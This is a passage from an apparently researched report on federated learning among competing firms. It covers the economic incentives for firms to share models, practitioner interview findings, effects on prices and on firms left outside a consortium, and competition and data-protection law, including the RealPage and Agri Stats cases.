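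Both gaining an improvement of this size and giving it to a rival could matter a great deal to an insurer. An insurer that can identify careful drivers can offer them lower prices and leave the riskier drivers to its competitors. If all insurers use the same model, none has this advantage. The simulation measured the improvement in accuracy but not the competition loss, because its insurers did not compete for customers.

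Chemical companies are at an earlier stage. *Federated Learning from Molecules to Processes* (Rittig and Kortmann, 2025) simulated companies that jointly trained one model to predict how pairs of substances behave in a mixture and another to describe a distillation column. The joint models were much more accurate than those the companies trained alone. Chemical datasets often contain only hundreds or thousands of experiments, so even a small partner can add a lot. But the data are expensive to produce and reveal which substances and processes a company is working on. Rittig and Kortmann found only a few earlier applications in chemical engineering, one of which slightly improved predictions by using data from several aluminium producers.

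### Developers of general AI models

There is no well-known case of two leading developers of general AI models training one together on their private data. Some may have done so confidentially, but developers have strong commercial reasons not to. Drug companies that share a model still have to find, test and sell their own drugs, whereas AI developers sell the model itself, so two that shared one would be selling almost the same product. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's analysis, similar products make sharing least attractive to the firm with more data.

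The technology is less of an obstacle. Rittig and Kortmann mention that researchers have already used federated learning to pretrain language models with billions of weights.

Developers could also train parts of a model separately and then combine them. In FlexOlmo, a language-model design from 2025 that Kuo and colleagues cite, each data owner trains its own module, called an expert, and the experts are joined in one model. An owner can later withdraw its expert without anyone having to retrain the rest. One researcher told Kuo and colleagues that this flexibility would help more organisations take part, because it is hard to decide once and for all which data to include in a language model. However, such combined models work less well when they have too many experts or the experts become too specialised.

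FlexOlmo came from researchers, not from an agreement between rival companies, and its design would not solve rivals' main problems. Everyone who receives the combined model benefits from every expert. Separate experts may also reveal more than an average does, because a rival with a full copy of the model can study each expert separately.

### What people in these projects report

In a 2022 position paper, *Barriers to the Practical Adoption of Federated Machine Learning in Cross-company Collaborations*, Müller, Gärtner and colleagues argue that contracts and payments are not enough to persuade companies to take part. They call for privacy techniques that non-experts can use. But they assume that competing companies behave like individuals with strong privacy concerns, who value anonymity more than money. They did not check this by interviewing or surveying companies, whose own accounts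 could show which obstacles matter most.

A year later, Müller, Zahn and Matthes (2023), in *Unlocking the Potential of Collaborative AI*, did ask practitioners. They held a focus group with five people from one company who were working on federated learning between companies, then interviewed five experts individually. The table shows the issues that came up most often and some that came up less.

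| Issue | Raised by the focus group | Experts who raised it, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the model and is responsible for it | Yes | 5 |
| How to divide revenue and costs | Yes | 4 |
| How to manage intellectual property | Yes | 4 |
| How the group negotiates and makes decisions | Yes | 4 |
| Whether the project will be profitable | No | 3 |
| Which data-protection rules apply | Yes | 2 |
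| Whom to admit and how to handle changes in membership | Yes | 2 |
| How to define and maintain quality | No | 2 |

The researchers conclude that the most critical challenges are managing the collaboration and dividing its rights, costs and rewards. Leakage does not appear as a separate issue, though some of the concern about intellectual property may reflect it. The ranking is only a rough guide because the sample included only five experts, three of them at large German software companies, and the researchers based their questions partly on problems they had found in the literature. The number of experts who mention a problem also does not show how often it stops a project.

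The larger study by Kuo and colleagues found similar priorities. Of its 21 interviewees, 11 had worked on systems already in use. The researchers compared the interviews with the 200 most-cited papers on cross-silo federated learning. The papers concentrated on technical matters such as reducing communication and coping with differences in data, while the interviewees talked more about organisational problems, such as decision-makers who had never heard of federated learning.

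Several of their examples show how a project can stall before privacy techniques become relevant:

- **Data quality.** Companies have to agree on formats and names, since one may call a field "address" and another "location". Some still keep their data in spreadsheets.
- **Law.** Every company's legal team has to approve the project, and privacy laws can differ even between states or provinces of one country.
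- **Cost.** A company has to pay for engineers and new systems when its existing ones may already work well enough.
- **Lack of commercial interest.** One finance project failed because the researchers wanted it more than the company did.

Unequal benefits were another major worry. Interviewees said that the organisations with the least or worst data tend to gain the most. As a result, groups usually form among organisations of similar size, which contribute about equally and all receive the final model. This fits the economic models described earlier. Only one interviewee had seen contributions measured in a real project, and academic researchers did that separately from the members' own system.

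Trust in the operator also mattered, but the interviewees gave different accounts of it. One said that outside organisations preferred to deal only with the coordinator and not with each other. Another expected that companies would eventually refuse to trust any single party. A third worked for a platform that used no special privacy techniques. It reassured customers by explaining that their data would stay in place and by pointing to its accreditations and compliance staff.

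A few interviewees mentioned work on homomorphic encryption but considered it too computationally demanding for training models. Researchers have measured low overheads for some small models, which suggests that this is not always true. Companies may therefore reject a technique because of its reputation, or because nobody on the project knows how to set it up.

Interviewees also suggested where rivals might cooperate first, such as two small competitors joining forces against a larger one. In finance, one researcher expected two big banks to go first, since a small company has too little data and influence to bring others together.

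The interviews are better evidence of what slows projects down than of why companies refuse to start them, because nearly everyone interviewed in the two studies already worked on federated learning or related technology. A company that rejected the idea at once, perhaps because it feared helping a rival, would probably not appear in either study.

### Does stronger protection make people more willing?

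Researchers can test this more directly by offering people the same deal with different levels of protection. Most evidence from such experiments concerns individuals.

*Rethinking consumers' data sharing decisions with the emergence of multi-party computation* reports a preliminary study of 300 consumers. Multi-party computation increased their trust and sense of control, reduced their privacy concerns, and made them more willing to share data. In *All of me?*, people chose between data-sharing offers, and the level of anonymity influenced their choices most, followed by the type of data.

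In a third experiment, *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025) asked 1,250 people in the United States about selling their data from the social network X. Some offers included a tool that removed sensitive information before the data left a person's device, but the tool did not significantly change people's willingness to sell.

These results do not necessarily conflict. Multi-party computation keeps data under the owner's control, while the removal tool only deletes parts of it before a sale. People may also pay more attention to privacy when they compare several offers with different levels of anonymity.

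None of the three experiments involves competition. A person who sells social media posts does not lose customers when the buyer trains a better model. Even a strong effect on individuals would therefore be weak evidence of how a company would act if its main worry is losing customers to rivals. Managers, lawyers and security staff also have to approve a company's decision, and any of them may block it.

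There is less evidence about companies. *Stimulating data marketplace adoption in manufacturing* (2026) surveyed 299 managers about a hypothetical marketplace for data from industrial machines and examined how their willingness to share relates to the control they expect to keep. The managers' decision is closer to the one a consortium member faces, but such marketplaces connect unrelated businesses, and selling machine data differs from training a model with a direct rival.

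### Why existing consortia cannot settle the question

The ten companies in MELLODDY joined a project that used secure aggregation, but this does not prove that secure aggregation persuaded them. The membership list does not show how many would have joined without it.

Projects also combine privacy techniques with other safeguards, so nobody can tell from one project which feature persuaded companies to take part. MELLODDY had private heads, contracts, an outside security audit and partners with a shared interest in better models. Swift's experiments had a coordinator that the banks own, and used no real data.

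Comparing projects does not solve this problem, because companies choose protections to suit the risks. Secure aggregation could look useless or even harmful if groups with sensitive data adopt it and still attract few members, while groups with less sensitive data grow quickly without it.

Jaywing's fraud syndicate and the projects that rely on contracts show that some organisations will cooperate without advanced privacy techniques. However, the Swedish healthcare providers did not extend their pilot after a regulator warned that their model weights might reveal patient data. Stronger protection might have saved that project, but it would not have given the providers a reason to collaborate if they had seen no benefit.

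An operator could learn more by varying its offers at random. It would include secure aggregation in some offers and not others, and within each group it would vary whether the company's direct rivals received the finished model. If secure aggregation made companies more likely to accept, fear of leakage was holding some of them back. If keeping the model from rivals had a larger effect, the prospect of losing ground to them was the bigger obstacle.

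Few industries have enough large companies for such a trial, so researchers might have to present the offers to several hundred managers as hypothetical choices. But managers risk nothing by accepting a hypothetical offer, much as the banks risked nothing by training on artificial payments.

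## What happens to prices, customers and firms left outside?

Companies deciding whether to train together look mainly at their own profits, but the decision also affects customers and the firms left out. In most economic models, customers gain from joint training even when it raises prices. Customers can lose if members deliberately weaken the models they train to avoid a price war, and they gain less if members exclude a firm whose data would have helped.

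### Higher prices for better products

*Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market* considers two firms that use data to improve their products. They decide whether to train together, how much data to contribute and what to charge. As in Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, γ measures how similar the products are, but here data raises quality instead of lowering costs:

$$\text{price}_i=v_i+f-q_i-\gamma\,q_j$$

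*v_i* is the product's initial quality, *f* is the improvement from data, and the *q*s are the quantities sold. If the firms train together, both contribute all their data, because a better product lets a firm charge more and sell more. The firm with less data always wants to join. The firm with more data agrees only if

$$\frac{f(D_1+D_2)-f(D_2)}{f(D_1+D_2)-f(D_1)}<\frac{2-\gamma^2}{\gamma}$$

*D*₁ is the larger firm's data and *D*₂ is the smaller firm's. The left side is the smaller firm's improvement from joint training divided by the larger firm's.

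Suppose both products start at a quality of 20. Training alone adds 8 to the larger firm's product and 4 to the smaller firm's, while training together adds 10 to each. Joint training therefore gives the larger firm 2 more than it would get alone and the smaller firm 6 more, a ratio of 3, and the larger firm agrees if γ is below about 0.56. The table applies the model's formulas to three markets. Customers' surplus is the most that customers would have paid minus what they do pay.

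| γ | Larger firm's price | Smaller firm's price | Larger firm's profit | Smaller firm's profit | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11.8 → 12.4 | 9.6 → 12.4 | 154 → 168 | 101 → 168 | 181 → 240 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 → 6.9 | 4.7 → 6.9 | 103 → 94 | 44 → 94 | 237 → 313 |
| 0.92 | 3.2 → 2.2 | 0.6 → 2.2 | 68 → 32 | 2 → 32 | 308 → 402 |

*Each cell compares training alone with training together.*

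At γ = 0.3, both firms and their customers gain, which the paper calls an "All-Win" situation. The paper proves that customers gain whenever both firms choose to train together. Both firms' prices also rise in these cases, because in this model a firm's profit goes up only if its price does. Customers still gain because quality rises by more than the price.

At γ = 0.7, the larger firm would lose about 9 and the smaller would gain about 50, so the smaller firm can afford to pay its rival to take part. At γ = 0.92, the larger firm would lose 36 and the smaller would gain only 30, too little to cover the loss. A subsidy therefore works only at intermediate levels of competition, here with γ between about 0.56 and 0.90. Below that range, the larger firm needs no payment to take part.

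Customers would gain from joint training in all three markets, including the one where no payment between the firms can make both willing to take part. In that market, the larger firm's refusal leaves customers 94 worse off, far more than the amount by which the subsidy falls short. Chen adds in *Federated Learning with Free-Riding in a Duopoly Market*, a later version of the paper, that fiercer competition does not necessarily benefit customers. In the example, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the larger firm withdraw, and customers' surplus falls from 267 to 217. It would have risen to 287 if the firms had kept training together.

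The model has no variable for privacy, but its formulas suggest what noise added for privacy would do. If noise cut the joint improvement from 10 to 9, the larger firm's gain in quality would fall from 2 to 1 and the smaller firm's from 6 to 5. The larger firm would then agree only if γ were below 0.37. At γ = 0.3 the training would still go ahead, but customers would gain 43 instead of 59.

Less leakage should have the opposite effect. At γ = 0.3 the larger firm gains about 14, so it would refuse if it expected leaks to cost it 20. If secure aggregation reduced that expected cost to 5, the firm would join, and its customers would get the full benefit because masks do not reduce the model's accuracy.

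### When products become too alike

In that model, γ does not change when the firms share a federated model, so their products stay different. If products differ only in accuracy, prices can collapse. In *Duopoly Business Competition in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Huang, Ke and Liu (2023) consider two firms whose customers all prefer a more accurate service but differ in how much they would pay for it. The firm with the better model charges more and serves the customers who value accuracy most, while its rival serves others at a lower price. If the two models are equally accurate, competition drives both firms' revenue to zero.

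*When Federated Learning Meets Oligopoly Competition* (Huang, Dachille and Liu, 2024) extends this to three firms. All three train together when they serve separate markets, but they tend to train alone when they compete for the same customers, even if joint training costs nothing. The paper's remedy is for firms to train together and then weaken their own models by different amounts, for example by adding noise or using a smaller model.

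The next table shows a two-firm case calculated with the 2023 paper's formulas. The amounts customers would pay for a perfect model are spread evenly between 0 and 100.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Prices | Revenue per potential customer | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm trains alone | 0.90 and 0.60 | 18.0 and 6.0 | 10.8 and 1.8 | 29.7 |
| The firms train together | 0.92 and 0.90 | 1.3 and 0.6 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 44.8 |
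| They train together, then one weakens its model | 0.92 and 0.55 | 21.8 and 6.5 | 12.8 and 1.9 | 27.8 |

Ordinary joint training raises customers' surplus by half but cuts the firms' revenue by over 90%, so they would refuse. Weakening one model makes both firms better off than if they had trained separately, but it makes their customers worse off.

In the three-firm paper's experiments on images, weakening the models raised revenues by up to 14.4% and social welfare by up to 19.5%. Social welfare here means the firms' revenues plus customers' surplus, so it can rise while customers lose. In the two-firm example, it rises from 42.3 to 42.5 although customers lose 1.9. A customer would need to see the two parts separately to know whether they gain or lose.

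Noise added for privacy would probably not prevent the price war, because it makes every member's version of the shared model worse by a similar amount and the products stay alike. To make the products differ, each firm has to add a different amount of noise after training. This keeps prices up but doesn't necessarily protect anyone's data.

Huang, Ke and Liu include privacy in their model as a cost that rises with the amount of data a firm uses in joint training. Firms that are more sensitive to this cost contribute less. When both firms have low privacy costs, competition improves the shared model, because each needs a better product to survive. When both have high costs, competition makes the shared model worse than it would be if the firms served separate markets. This suggests that better protection against leakage could remove an obstacle to contributing and also make competition a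 reason to contribute.

Customers may also lose the chance of a second opinion. Einav and Rosenfeld measure customers' welfare by the share for whom at least one firm is accurate. Suppose two firms are each correct for 80% of customers and their errors are independent. At least one firm is then correct for 96% of customers. If both switch to a joint model that is correct for 85%, that share falls to 85%. The loss matters where customers can try another provider, such as after a bank mistakenly rejects a loan application, but it matters less where they cannot tell which firm is right.

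Einav and Rosenfeld found that competition between only a few firms quickly brought this share to its maximum, as the firms specialised in different groups of users. Consortium members could recover some of this variety by adapting the shared model to their own customers.

*Markets for Models* (2025) analyses firms that all sell the same kind of model. Buying from a second firm reduces random error but not the systematic error the models share, and prices fall as more firms enter. Jointly trained copies with identical weights would share their random errors too, so a newcomer selling another copy could compete only on price.

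### An established firm and a newcomer

Joint training can help a newcomer enter a market, but only if the established firm agrees. *Coopetition in Heterogeneous Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Dachille and Liu, 2024), the source of the taxi example, studies this over two periods. In the first, the established firm trains its own model and sets a price. In the second, a newcomer arrives, the two firms decide whether to train together, and then they compete on price.

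The established firm therefore has to think ahead when it sets its first price. If the two firms' data differ, it can have reason to serve fewer customers in the first period and compete harder on price in the second. Some early customers then go without the service, while later ones pay lower prices.

The firms do not always train together. In a test with HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, joint training improved the models too little to offset the loss from competition, so the newcomer had to compete using a model trained only on its own data.

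The paper leaves privacy techniques to future work. By its logic, adding noise would make refusal more likely, because it would reduce a gain that may already be small. Secure aggregation would ease the fear of leaks without reducing the gain, but the established firm would still want to keep a new competitor weak.

### Smaller firms against a dominant one

Smaller firms often have a stronger reason to cooperate when they face a company with far more data. In *Coopetition Against an Amazon*, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2020) model retailers that try to guess which product each customer wants. Prices are fixed, and a customer who gets the right offer from several retailers picks one of them at random.

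In a version of their example, two small retailers each know a different yes-or-no fact about a customer. Customers want product A if the two facts match and product B if they differ. Both facts are "no" for 55% of customers and "yes" for 5%, and each of the two mixed types makes up 20%. Without sharing, each retailer does best to offer A when its own fact is "no" and B when it is "yes". Both then guess wrong for the 5% with two "yes" facts, and only one guesses right for each mixed type. A dominant firm, if present, knows both facts.

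| Market | Sales of each small retailer | Sales of the dominant firm | Customers offered what they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two retailers, no sharing | 47.5% | None | 95% |
| Two retailers, full sharing | 50.0% | None | 100% |
| With a dominant firm, no sharing | 28.3% | 43.3% | 100% |
| With a dominant firm, full sharing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

Sharing raises each small retailer's sales by 5% when they compete only with each other and by 18% when they also face the dominant firm. In the second case, all of the extra sales come from the dominant firm, and customers gain nothing directly because that firm was already offering them the right product. Customers could benefit if sharing kept the small retailers in business and this kept prices lower, but a model with fixed prices cannot show this.

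A dominant rival does not always encourage sharing. Suppose the two retailers' combined data still leaves them unsure about one group of customers, of whom 50% want A, 30% want B and 20% want C. Without sharing, one retailer offers A, and the other offers C because that retailer cannot tell these customers from others who want C. If the retailers share and have no dominant rival, one offers A and the other offers B, and together they sell to 80% of the group instead of 70%.

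With a dominant rival, both firms would offer A after sharing, since a third of A's sales (16.7%) exceeds half of B's (15%). Their combined sales would be 33.3%, down from 35% when they knew less and offered different products.

Privacy in this model depends on a mediator that collects the retailers' data and decides what each may learn. The mediator can be a trusted third party or a cryptographic protocol such as federated learning. When one retailer would lose from full sharing, the best arrangement gives that retailer all the information and the other only part. Ordinary federated averaging cannot do this, because every member receives the same weights. The arrangement would also fail if the other retailer could infer the rest from what it received, so preventing leakage here also determines how the firms divide the gains.

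The model does not include noise, but its example can be used for a rough calculation. If the small retailers rely on a shared prediction that is wrong for some customers, an error rate of 5% cancels their gain from sharing when they compete only with each other, and an error rate of 15% cancels it when they also compete with a dominant firm. Small firms that face a dominant firm may therefore be able to tolerate more noise and still gain from sharing.

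### Firms outside the group

A consortium can harm a firm by making its competitors better, even without refusing to sell it anything. The market-share formula that Colin-Mourre and colleagues use gives a sense of the effect. Suppose three equal firms each have a precision of 0.70, and customers respond to precision as in the earlier examples (*r* = 2). Joint training raises the participants' precision to 0.81, whether two firms take part or all three.

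| Who trains together | Each member's profit | Outsider's profit | Average precision for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None are members | 0.233 | 0.70 |
| Two firms | 0.295 | 0.190 | 0.78 |
| All three firms | 0.270 | None are outside | 0.81 |

The firm left outside loses 18% of its profit, even though its own model is as good as before. The two members earn more without it, and they would gain from admitting it only if its data raised the joint precision above about 0.885. A smaller improvement would still help customers, so the members may turn away a firm whose data would have improved the service for everyone.

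Equal-gain contracts protect members only from one another. As the members improve, they can still take customers from firms outside the group.

Real consortia have required companies to contribute data in order to join. According to Understanding AI, only the drug companies that provide the training data can use the federated version of OpenFold3. This discourages free-riding, but it also excludes a young company that has good chemists but few structures to contribute. The exclusion matters less because anyone can use the original OpenFold3.

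Privacy gives members a reason to restrict access, since each additional person with a copy of the model is another possible attacker. Strong differential privacy for individual records would make a wider release safer, though it would not hide patterns across a company's records. Members could also exclude rivals for commercial reasons and claim they did it for privacy, which outsiders would find hard to check.

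For drug companies, a shared model can also reduce dependence on a powerful supplier. OpenFold has used about $17 million worth of donated computing. Understanding AI points out that this works out to about $460,000 for each of its 37 supporters, which is cheaper than a commercial licence. Supporters also get early access to the models and a vote on research priorities.

Their concern about dependence has become more pressing. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced a more powerful model for drug discovery and kept it private. According to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Isomorphic has deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis, and is also developing its own drugs. A company that relied on Isomorphic alone would be buying an essential tool from a competitor.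 Johnson & Johnson has both options, since it also helped train the federated model.

How much outsiders lose depends on whether they can catch up without the members' data. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed the open model Boltz-2, told Nature that he did not think private data was essential to Isomorphic's results. If better methods and public data are enough, a members-only model gives its owners a temporary lead, but if private structures matter more, the lead could last as long as the members keep adding them.

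Small firms may also become dependent on a large company at the centre of a network. The models from Eli Lilly's TuneLab should help small firms survive, but Lilly learns from all the participants, and each of them relies on Lilly for access. The small firms could become stronger competitors and still find it harder to leave, especially if they stopped developing their own models. Secure aggregation would not change this, because it hides each firm's update but gives the firm no control over the finished model.

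### Reasons to collect new data

Joint training makes better use of existing data, but it can weaken a company's reasons to collect more. Under Colin-Mourre and colleagues' formula, if one of two equal firms with a precision of 0.70 pays for new data that raises only its own precision to 0.75, its profit increases by 0.051. If the firms train together and the data raises both to 0.75, the paying firm's profit increases by 0.025, about half as much for the same cost.

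Payments between members can restore some of that reward, as in *Cooperate to Compete*. *Cooperate to Compete* also found that larger differences between members' data increased demand for artificial records but lowered social welfare. It counts only the members' own benefits as social welfare, so the result does not show whether customers gained or lost.

The danger is probably smaller where companies would collect the data anyway. A drug company determines protein structures to develop drugs, and a bank records payments because it has to process them. Joint training is more likely to reduce spending on data whose main use is to improve the shared model, such as broad surveys of molecules that no member is developing.

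### Evidence from real markets

The effects on prices and market shares in this section come from mathematical models and simulations. MELLODDY, the Federated OpenFold3 group and Swift have announced results on how well their trained models work, but not on what members later charged or how many customers they won.

Any effect on prices would appear sooner in car insurance than in drugs, because car insurers change their prices often and compete on their predictions of risk. A molecule that a company chooses today may take a decade or more to reach patients, and its price will depend heavily on patents and health insurers. Researchers could compare car insurance premiums before and after insurers began training together, in regions where members compete with each other and regions where they do not. They would also need data from insurers outside the group, since members' records alone cannot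 show whether the group won customers because it served them better or because a capable rival was left out of the training.

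## What does competition law let rivals share?

Competition law usually lets rivals train a model together if doing so helps each of them make a better product and they still decide separately what to sell and at what price. They risk breaking the law if the training reveals how a rival will behave, or if the shared model steers their prices. Secure aggregation can hide a rival's plans, but it doesn't stop a shared model from recommending the same price to everyone.

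### How shared information can raise prices

Companies can keep prices high without agreeing to do so if each knows what the others are doing. A company hesitates to raise its price when rivals might undercut it. If it sees their prices and output every week, it can raise its price with more confidence and quickly notice when a rival undercuts it.

The US government says this happened in the meat industry. According to the complaint in *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (Federal Register, 2026), Agri Stats took data directly from the accounting systems of chicken, pork and turkey producers. It returned detailed, loosely anonymised reports on their prices, costs and output, often within a week. In 2009 the head of one chicken producer told investors it made no sense to increase production, because the Agri Stats data showed nobody else was going to.

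Agri Stats audited the data and gave reports only to producers that supplied complete data. A consortium might adopt both practices to prevent free-riding, but the complaint describes them as aids to collusion, because competitors coordinate more easily when they can trust each other's figures. Agri Stats also refused to sell the reports to meat buyers. The Justice Department's acting antitrust chief called it "a significant red flag" when companies share information with their closest competitors but keep it from everyone else.

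A settlement proposed in May 2026 would ban Agri Stats from sharing non-public prices and most data on individual companies or plants. The remaining data would have to be at least 45 days old on average, and buyers could purchase most of it.

### Europe's rules

In the European Union, an exchange of information between competitors can be illegal if it could reduce their uncertainty about each other's future behaviour. The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) explains the current law, including the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), which cover cooperation between competitors. The table summarises the main factors.

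| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Technical questions common to the industry | Prices, costs, capacity or business plans |
| Age | Several times older than a typical contract or pricing cycle | Current, or about the future |
| Detail | Totals that nobody can trace to one company | Figures for an identifiable company |
| Access | Customers can easily get the same information | Only competitors receive it |
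| Frequency | Rare, compared with how often prices change | Frequent or in real time |
| Market | Many different firms | A few similar firms with similar products |

Whether rivals can lawfully share information depends on several factors together. When a few firms dominate a stable market, even aggregate figures may help them coordinate. A single meeting where rivals exchange information can be enough to break the law.

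A company can also break the law by receiving information. If it gets sensitive information from a competitor and stays in the market, the authorities presume that it uses the information unless it publicly objects or reports the exchange. The guidelines define information broadly, including data processed into another form, so a model update that reveals a rival's sales plans could probably count even though it is only a list of numbers. There seems to be no decision yet on a federated-learning consortium.

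The guidelines also apply to data pools, in which competitors combine their data. The law firm Steptoe's *Key guidelines in light of the new EU Horizontal Guidelines* says that a neutral trustee can run the pool but should aggregate the data so that members cannot separate it again. *When Talking Things Through Is the Problem, Not the Solution* (2024), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, recommends either third parties or "clean teams", small groups of employees who handle rivals' information and keep it from colleagues who make commercial decisions.

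Lawyers wanted more detail. Van Bael & Bellis (2023) regret that the guidelines contain little about clean teams, and in *Data transfer, data pools and data spaces*, Lundqvist (2025) argues that the Commission missed a chance to give clear guidance on data pools.

Secure aggregation can do much of a trustee's job, and unlike a human trustee, the coordinator never sees the individual contributions. But with only two members, it does not meet the standard that Steptoe describes, because each member can work out the other's update. A consortium that relies on secure aggregation as a legal safeguard needs enough members and rules for what happens when one leaves.

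A company that shares sensitive information through an intermediary can still be liable if it could reasonably have foreseen that the intermediary would pass the information to competitors, and it accepted that risk. Since researchers have published many attacks on unmasked updates, a company that allows a coordinator to circulate such updates may struggle to argue that a leak was unforeseeable. The intermediary can be liable too if it knowingly contributes to the competitors' illegal aims.

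Competition authorities also consider whether an exchange harms firms outside the group. The European Union cites an Irish data pool that helped car insurers detect fraudulent claims. Its members had 98% of the market, so an insurer without access could be at a serious disadvantage. A fraud-detection consortium that included most of a country's banks could raise the same concern, even if its model benefited customers.

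An exchange that restricts competition may still be legal if it brings real improvements, benefits consumers by more than it harms competition, goes no further than necessary, and leaves enough competition in the market. The guidelines accept that sharing data may help companies develop new products. An exchange that is part of a wider lawful project, such as joint production, is also allowed if it is proportionate and the project needs it.

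### The United States without guidelines

In December 2024, the two US competition agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. According to Mondaq's *DOJ, FTC Seek Public Comment on Restoring Guidelines Governing Competitor Collaborations*, one reason was that the guidelines did not address artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing or data sharing. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* reports that the agencies told companies to consult the statutes and past cases instead.

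The agencies, under new leadership, began work on replacement guidelines in February 2026. The FTC asked for comments by 24 April on topics including algorithmic pricing and data sharing. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not seem to have released a new text as of early December.

The withdrawal did not change the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 still bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts judge most collaborations by weighing their harms to competition against their benefits. But a company's lawyers now have less guidance when they decide whether to approve a project.

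A consortium can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the consortium's plan. Several antitrust experts recommend requesting one in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November. They were discussing whether AI developers may agree to delay new capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed a special exemption from competition law but thought guidance would help. One asked for prompt replies, a reasonable concern for companies that have already assembled staff and data.

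### When the shared algorithm is the problem

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that competing landlords used the software to share sensitive data. It separately alleged that the landlords had agreed to use software designed to align their prices. RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) distinguishes between training a model and running it. When RealPage's software calculates a rent, it may generally use only the landlord's own data and public information. RealPage may train its models on non-public data from other landlords if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a lease still in force. Its existing models may not identify geographic differences within a state, and future models may not identify any within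 the country.

These limits would probably apply to federated learning if RealPage used it. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) defines training as any process of analysing data to create or adjust a model, wherever the data is stored. With one narrow exception, it also bars RealPage from giving landlords each other's non-public data through the software, regardless of the data's "form, aggregation, anonymization, or age". Secure aggregation would not make current rents acceptable as training data.

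The settlement restricts common pricing even when nobody shares secrets. If a building has too little history of its own, RealPage can estimate how demand responds to rent using an artificial curve, which by definition it makes without non-public data or records of actual leases. But it may not use the same curve for competing owners in one local area, because this could align their rents.

A small example shows why secrecy does not solve the problem. Suppose two landlords each have 100 flats, all let at $1,000 a month.

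| Who raises the rent to $1,100 | Tenants lost by each landlord that raises it | Monthly income of each landlord that raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | $100,000, with rents unchanged |
| One landlord | 15 | $93,500 |
| Both landlords | 3 | $106,700 |

If one of two competing landlords raised its rent alone, it would lose money because many tenants would move to the other. Suppose the two train a joint model on records from a period when both followed the same rent recommendations. Their rents mostly rose together, so the model estimates that an increase drives away only 3% of tenants, and it recommends a rent of $1,100 to both. Secure aggregation could hide each landlord's records and differential privacy could hide each tenant's, but the model would still recommend $1,100.

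In July 2026 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, one of the property managers it had sued. The *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) would bar the company from using outside pricing software trained on other owners' non-public data, unless the software meets the RealPage terms. It would also bar Willow Bridge from agreeing with competing owners or managers to use a particular pricing product.

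These settlements show what the department will accept from two companies in one industry, but they do not establish what is legal for everyone. The department says that suitable limits depend on the facts of each industry. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reports that a court approved the RealPage terms in May, but describes the approval as final in the headline and preliminary in the summary.

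European companies face a similar risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company involved in illegal pricing cannot escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices. The Commission is also investigating exchanges of information through automated pricing software.

### A toxicity model and a rent model

Drug companies that jointly train a model to predict toxicity have a fairly strong legal case, because the model does not help them set prices and each company still chooses which drugs to develop. The main danger is that training could leak the characteristics of future products, since the Commission has treated exchanges of this information as a serious restriction of competition. Masks and private heads can therefore reduce legal risk as well as protect trade secrets.

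| | Shared toxicity model | Shared rent model |
|---|---|---|
| Data behind the updates | Laboratory results | Rents, vacancies and lease renewals |
| What a leak could reveal | A company's research plans | A landlord's current prices and vacancies |
| What secure aggregation achieves | Removes much of the legal concern if the group is large enough | Hides each landlord's data but leaves the recommendations unchanged |
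| Main remaining concern | Firms outside the group cannot compete | Members charge similar, higher rents |

A shared model of car-insurance claims falls between these examples. It predicts an insurer's costs, which strongly influence premiums. According to the guidelines, pooling information about risk can benefit consumers, for example by making insurance available to people who could not otherwise get it. If the insurers also shared the formula that turns expected claims into premiums, the arrangement would look much more like the rent model. A consortium can lower its legal risk by limiting the joint model to predicting claims and leaving each insurer to set its own prices.

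### Personal data in updates and models

Data-protection law applies separately from competition law and protects the people whose data is used. In the European Union, a company that trains a model on customers' records is processing personal data and needs a legal basis, even if the records never leave its computers. An update or a finished model also counts as personal data if someone could identify a person from it by means they are reasonably likely to use.

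Two warnings described earlier matter legally under this test. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) advises against assuming that updates are anonymous, and the Swedish regulator was concerned about the healthcare providers' model weights.

Record-level differential privacy can strengthen the argument that a model is anonymous if ε is low. It helps much less with competition law, because record-level noise does not hide a company's pricing strategy.

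### Ownership and liability

A consortium's contract has to settle who owns the model and who pays if something goes wrong. The law firm Goodwin's *Proprietary Data and Specialist AI* (2026) discusses such contracts, using Eli Lilly's TuneLab as an example. Lilly values the data behind its models at more than $1 billion but lets smaller companies use the models for free. Goodwin sees "no established answers" about who owns the improvements that come from those companies' updates, or what rights a company keeps if its data has visibly shaped a model. The five companies in the Federated OpenFold3 project dealt with this by owning the weights themselves.

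A company cannot easily take back its contribution, because deleting its files does not remove what the model learned from them. A contract should therefore state whether the other members may keep using the model after a company leaves. It should also forbid members from trying to extract each other's data. Goodwin points out that trade-secret law does not protect against reverse engineering unless a contract prohibits it.

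Members also need each company to promise that it had the right to use its training data. If one did not, the others' work based on the model, including applications to drug regulators, could be challenged. Secure aggregation makes it harder to tell whose data caused the problem. Members can agree to share any resulting losses, or require each company to keep records of its training data that an independent auditor can inspect if a dispute arises.
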